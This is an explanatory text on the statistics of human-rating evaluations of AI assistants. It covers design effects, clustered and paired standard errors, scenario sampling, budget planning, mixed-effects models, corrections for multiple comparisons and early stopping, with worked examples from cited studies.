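Suppose 100 people each have five conversations with the same assistant and rate all five. A generous person will tend to give five high ratings, so the last four add less information than ratings from four new people would. The correlation between two ratings from the same person, ρ, measures this. It is also the share of the variance in ratings that comes from lasting differences between people. If each person gives m ratings, the variance of the assistant's mean grows by the *design effect*:

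design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If 100 people give five ratings each and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 2.2. The 500 ratings then carry only as much information as about 227 independent ones (500 / 2.2), and the correct standard error is √2.2, or 1.48, times the simple one. If s is 1.4, the standard error is 0.093 instead of 0.063. Collecting more ratings from the same people soon helps very little, because at this correlation 100 people can never provide more information than 333 independent ratings (100 / 0.3).

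The easiest remedy is to average each person's ratings first and treat the averages as the data. Suppose three people each give two ratings: 6 and 5, 4 and 4, and 3 and 2. If we treat these as six independent ratings, the standard error is 0.58. The three averages are 5.5, 4 and 2.5, and their standard error is 0.87.

If some people gave more ratings than others, a *clustered standard error* is more convenient:

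SE = (1/n) × √(sum over people of Dₚ²)

Here n is the total number of ratings, and Dₚ is the sum of the differences between person p's ratings and the overall mean. When one person's ratings are similar, these differences add up before they are squared, which increases the standard error. The formula is accurate only with many people. With the three in the example, it gives 0.71, which is too low.

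Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this method to automatic benchmarks, where several questions often share one reading passage. On the reading test DROP, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the simple standard error was 0.44, which implies a design effect of about 9. Understated standard errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing, who found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

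In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) simulated human ratings of equally good summarising programs, with 100 documents and three judgments per summary, and varied the number of raters from 3 to 300. Standard tests that ignored who gave which rating found false differences up to eight times as often as they should have, and the problem was worse with fewer raters. Readers often can't check for this, because only 26 of the 95 published studies they surveyed fully described how they divided the work among raters.

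### Five people and 85 votes

Kim, Godiva and Ro (2026), in *CounselPlex*, present a voice model for emotional support and compare it with an earlier model, PersonaPlex, that they had trained on the same conversations. Five people on Prolific listened to the same 20 pairs of replies:

| Person | Preferred CounselPlex | Preferred PersonaPlex | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
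| 3 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 52 | 33 | 15 |

CounselPlex won 52 of the 85 votes that weren't ties, or 61%. If these were independent votes from 85 people, z would be 2.06, just above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. But the votes came from only five people, all of whom preferred CounselPlex more often. If the models were equally good, all five people would prefer the same model with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵. A test that counts each person once therefore gives p = 0.0625, which is not significant at the 5% level.

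Five people can't produce a smaller p-value on this test, so the study could not have reached significance however strongly they preferred CounselPlex. With six people, a unanimous result would give p = 0.031. A t-test on each person's win rate, which also uses the size of each lead, gives a p-value of about 0.02. But with so few data points, this result depends heavily on the assumption that such win rates follow a bell curve.

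The votes are also dependent because all five people judged the same pairs. If one CounselPlex reply was especially good, it could win five votes. Kim and colleagues report an agreement score (Fleiss' kappa) of 0.139, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using that as a rough estimate of ρ, with about four votes per pair, gives a design effect of 1.45 and lowers z from 2.06 to 1.7. In this study, the pairs probably add more uncertainty than the people do, because win rates varied less from person to person than chance alone would usually produce.

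Dependence matters less when the evidence is strong. The same paper compares the models on 6,278 conversational turns scored by a language model and gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁴. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this overstates the precision because the turns come from only 535 conversations. But even if ρ were 0.3, z would fall only from about 17 to 8.

### When the same dependence helps

If each person rates both assistants, a generous person raises both scores, and the generosity cancels out when the researcher subtracts one from the other. For n people who each rate both assistants once, the variance of the difference is:

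variance of difference = 2s²(1 − ρ) / n

Here ρ is the correlation between a person's two ratings. With s = 1.4 and ρ = 0.3, the standard error is 0.166 if 100 people rate both assistants, and 0.198 if two separate groups of 100 people rate one assistant each. Detecting a gap of 0.3 points with 80% power would take 684 people in separate groups (684 conversations), but only 239 people if everyone rated both assistants (478 conversations). At ρ = 0.5, 171 people rating both would be enough.

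A team that runs this design but analyses it with the formula for separate groups will report a standard error that is too large and may miss a real difference. The data have to stay linked by person. (Miller recommends the same paired analysis for benchmarks. His worked example says that a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance by a third, but his formula gives a half.)

People also differ in which assistant they prefer, and subtraction doesn't remove that. If one person makes several comparisons, the differences are clustered by person. This problem arose in a small live test of a voice model in *Local or Escalate?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026). One version answered every question itself, and the other passed questions it was likely to get wrong to a stronger model. Thirteen participants made 16 comparisons, so some made more than one. The version that passed questions on won nine comparisons,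 lost three and tied four.

To calculate confidence intervals for the average ratings, He and colleagues used a *bootstrap* that resamples participants. Each round draws 13 participants at random from the original 13, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It includes all of each drawn participant's conversations and calculates the average ratings. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Resampling single conversations would have treated conversations from the same person as independent.

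Resampling doesn't make up for a small sample. For an average over 13 people, a resampling interval is typically about 14% narrower than one from the t-distribution, which allows for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* similarly warns that the usual error bars on small benchmarks often greatly understate the uncertainty. Nine wins and three losses would also not be unusual between equal systems (p = 0.15), even if all the comparisons were independent. He and colleagues call the results preliminary.

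### Scenarios are a sample too

A team that tests two assistants on ten scenarios usually wants to know how they handle that kind of conversation in general. With ten other scenarios, the gap between them would have been different. Miller treats benchmark questions in this way, as a random draw from all the questions that someone might have written. If both assistants get every scenario equally often, and different people rate each conversation, the variance of the gap is:

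variance of gap = τ²/K + 2s²/N

K is the number of scenarios and N is the number of conversations per assistant. τ is the standard deviation of the true gap across scenarios, and s is the standard deviation of ratings for one assistant in one scenario. Adding participants reduces only the second term.

Suppose τ is 0.8 and s is 1.3. With ten scenarios and 120 conversations per assistant, the standard error of the gap is 0.30. Collecting ten times as many conversations on the same scenarios lowers it only to 0.26, and no number of participants can bring it below 0.25. Spreading the original 120 conversations over 40 scenarios lowers it to 0.21.

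The value of τ here is invented. τ will be smaller for assistants with similar strengths, but it can be large. For example, Voxtral's lead over GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview differed by about 1.1 points between tool-calling tasks and other conversations.

In the voice study, each of the 40 tool-calling tasks came up about once per assistant, so the spread of the ratings includes the variation between tasks, and the simple standard error covers it. But the tasks came from only eight areas. An assistant that can't use the simulated calendar will probably fail all five calendar tasks, so these provide less information than five independent tasks would. In the Speech Agent Arena, most models have about 20 calls for each of the 35 scenarios. More calls would make the estimates for those scenarios more precise, but would reveal little about other kinds of call.

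If a clinic receives exactly five kinds of call and the study includes all five, the scenarios are the full set rather than a sample, and the first term disappears. A team should decide whether its scenarios are a full set or a sample before it calculates an interval, because the same ratings can give a narrow interval for the scenarios tested and a wide one for similar scenarios in general.

### Dividing a budget between scenarios and people

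If new scenarios cost nothing, the best plan is to use each one once per assistant. In practice, someone has to write and test them. If a scenario costs c₁ and a conversation costs c₂, the best number of conversations per scenario for each assistant is:

r = (s/τ) × √(c₁/c₂)

At the voice study's rate of $3.00 per conversation and an assumed $40 per scenario, with the same s and τ as before, r is about six. The table compares ways to spend about $3,000 on two assistants:

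| Scenarios | Conversations per scenario, each assistant | Conversations per assistant | Standard error of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 1 | 66 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 6 | 240 | 0.17 |
| 19 | 20 | 380 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 56 | 448 | 0.30 |

The last plan has the most conversations but gives the least precise result. The number of conversations per scenario doesn't have to be exactly optimal, since 12 would still give a standard error of about 0.18.

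Research on third-party raters involves the same choice, but its advice seems contradictory. Steen and Markert found that, for a fixed number of judgments, rating each summary once gave more reliable comparisons of summarization programs than rating fewer summaries several times. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also found that rankings were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings per document on half as many documents.

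Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) often found the opposite in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. In one of their datasets, the same 123 people rated all 350 conversations for safety. The researchers resampled these ratings to simulate two models, then made one worse by randomly altering 30% of its responses. On three of their eight measures, 1,000 ratings were enough to tell the models apart, but only if they came from 100 people rating the same ten conversations.

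The two groups measured different things. Steen and Markert wanted each program's average score, and adding items does the most to improve the estimate of an average. The three measures used by Pandita and colleagues depend on how opinion divides on each conversation, for example whether 20% or 40% of people find it unsafe, so they need many raters per conversation. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) likewise concludes that the best split between items and raters per item depends on the measure. A study that compares average satisfaction should therefore favour more scenarios, while one that measures how much people disagree about a reply needs many raters for that reply.

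Pandita and colleagues also show that an analysis understates the uncertainty when it ignores that the same people rated every conversation. With 5,000 safety ratings, the p-value on one measure was 0.019 when the simulation drew new raters for each conversation and 0.045 when it kept the same raters throughout. In a dataset of social media comments, which people rated in batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 on four measures.

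### One model for people and scenarios

When people rate several conversations and scenarios also repeat, a clustered standard error based on people alone leaves out the scenarios. A *mixed-effects model* handles both. It describes each rating as a sum:

rating = assistant + participant + scenario + (assistant in that scenario) + remainder

The assistant's average is a *fixed effect*, one specific quantity that the team wants to know. The participant's generosity, the scenario's difficulty and the assistant's particular success in that scenario are *random effects*. The model treats them as draws from bell curves centred on zero and estimates each curve's width. For two assistants, τ² is twice the variance of the fourth term, so the team can plan its next study using the τ from a model fitted to an earlier one.

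In R, the model can be written as `rating ~ assistant + (1 | participant) + (1 + assistant | scenario)`. If each participant rates several conversations with each assistant, `(1 + assistant | participant)` also allows people to differ in which assistant they prefer. Steen and Markert included both kinds of variation, for raters and for documents, in a cumulative model for ordered scores.

The model can separate sources of variation only if the study design allows it. In the voice study, each person gave one overall rating, so the model can't separate a participant's generosity from the remaining variation. With only four or five scenarios, the estimate of how much scenarios vary will be very rough. For a simple comparison with equal numbers throughout, averaging by person or by scenario is easier and gives similar results. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, provides paired and clustered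 methods for teams that don't want to program them. It is designed for benchmark results, but an analyst can use the same methods for ratings.

### Twenty-one comparisons

Seven assistants make 21 pairs. If all seven were equally good, each pair would have a 5% chance of showing a significant difference, and the chance of at least one among the 21 would be about 44%. In the voice study, 16 of the 21 gaps in overall satisfaction have a z above 1.96, and some of those may be due to chance.

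The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false difference to at most 5%. For 21 tests, a pair needs a p-value below 0.05 / 21, or 0.0024, which means a z of at least 3.04, and twelve pairs meet this threshold.

*Holm's method* gives the same protection and never finds fewer differences. It works as follows:

1. Put the p-values in order, smallest first.
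2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 / 21, the next with 0.05 / 20, the next with 0.05 / 19, and so on.
3. Stop at the first one that is too large. Only the pairs before it count as significant.

In the voice study, the same 12 pairs pass. The thirteenth, GPT-4o mini's lead over Voxtral, also passes because its p-value of 0.0038 is below its limit of 0.05 / 9, or 0.0056. The procedure stops at the next pair, Qwen3-Omni's lead over GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview, because its p-value of 0.0096 is above its limit of 0.0063.

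| Method | z needed | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.96 | 16 |
| Tukey's method, which Steen and Markert used | 2.95 | 12 |
| Bonferroni | 3.04 | 12 |
| Holm | 3.04, then gradually lower | 13 |

Three gaps are significant only without a correction: GPT-4o-audio-preview's lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini's lead over Qwen3-Omni, and Qwen3-Omni's lead over GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview. A team that had planned only one of these comparisons before collecting data could use the uncorrected result, but a reader who picks the most interesting of the 21 gaps should use the corrected one.

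All these corrections limit the chance of even one false difference, which may be stricter than necessary for a team that is only deciding which assistants to test further. The *Benjamini-Hochberg method* is designed to keep the expected share of false differences among the significant ones below 5%, and all 16 pairs are significant under it.

The voice study also had five rating dimensions, which makes 105 tests. If the assistants were equal on everything, about five tests would be significant by chance. The z values calculated from the published averages exceed 1.96 in 72 of the 105 tests, and 42 survive a Bonferroni correction, which now requires a z of 3.49. For overall satisfaction alone, the number of pairs that pass falls from 12 to 10. A team that names overall satisfaction as its primary dimension in advance avoids this loss. Bonferroni is too cautious here because the five scores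 tend to rise and fall together.

### How uncertain the ranks are

A ranking from 1 to 7 looks more definite than the ratings behind it. The pairwise tests give a range for each assistant. Its best possible rank is one place below all the assistants that are significantly better, and its worst is one place above all those that are significantly worse. With Holm's method, the overall ratings support these ranges:

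| Assistant | Published rank | Range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio-preview | 1 | 1–2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 1–4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3 | 2–4 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 4 | 2–6 |
| Voxtral | 5 | 4–6 |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview | 6 | 4–7 |
| Ultravox | 7 | 6–7 |

Qwen3-Omni could rank anywhere from second to sixth, and the results don't support a claim that it beat Voxtral or that Gemini beat it. Steen and Markert reported their results in a similar form. In their ranking of systems by summary coherence, first and second place were clear, while the next two systems were tied as "3/4".

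Ranks also don't show how far apart the assistants' ratings are, and they depend on which assistants are included. Adding a new assistant with a rating of 4.6 would move GPT-4o mini from third to fourth even if its own rating stayed the same. A results table should therefore give the averages and their standard errors as well as the ranks.

### Stopping when the result looks significant

Testing the same pair repeatedly as the ratings come in is another form of multiple comparison. Each test is another chance for random variation to produce a significant result, and a team that stops at the first one never collects the data that might have reversed it. The false-positive rate is about 8% with two equally spaced tests, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty.

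Stopping early also exaggerates the gap, for the same reason that small studies do. If s is 1.4 and the team checks the results after the first 50 conversations per assistant, it will stop there only if the observed gap is at least 0.55 points.

A team can still check its results early if it sets stricter thresholds in advance. *Pocock's method* requires a z of 2.41 at each of five checks. The *O'Brien-Fleming method* requires about 4.56 at the first check, then 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and finally 2.04. The O'Brien-Fleming method suits most preference studies because it stops a study early only for a very large difference and leaves the final test almost as sensitive as usual.

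Both methods assume the team planned the looks. Adding 50 participants because the first result was "almost significant" is also an extra look, even if the team didn't plan it. The team should then report the original sample size and result along with the final ones, or repeat the study with new participants.
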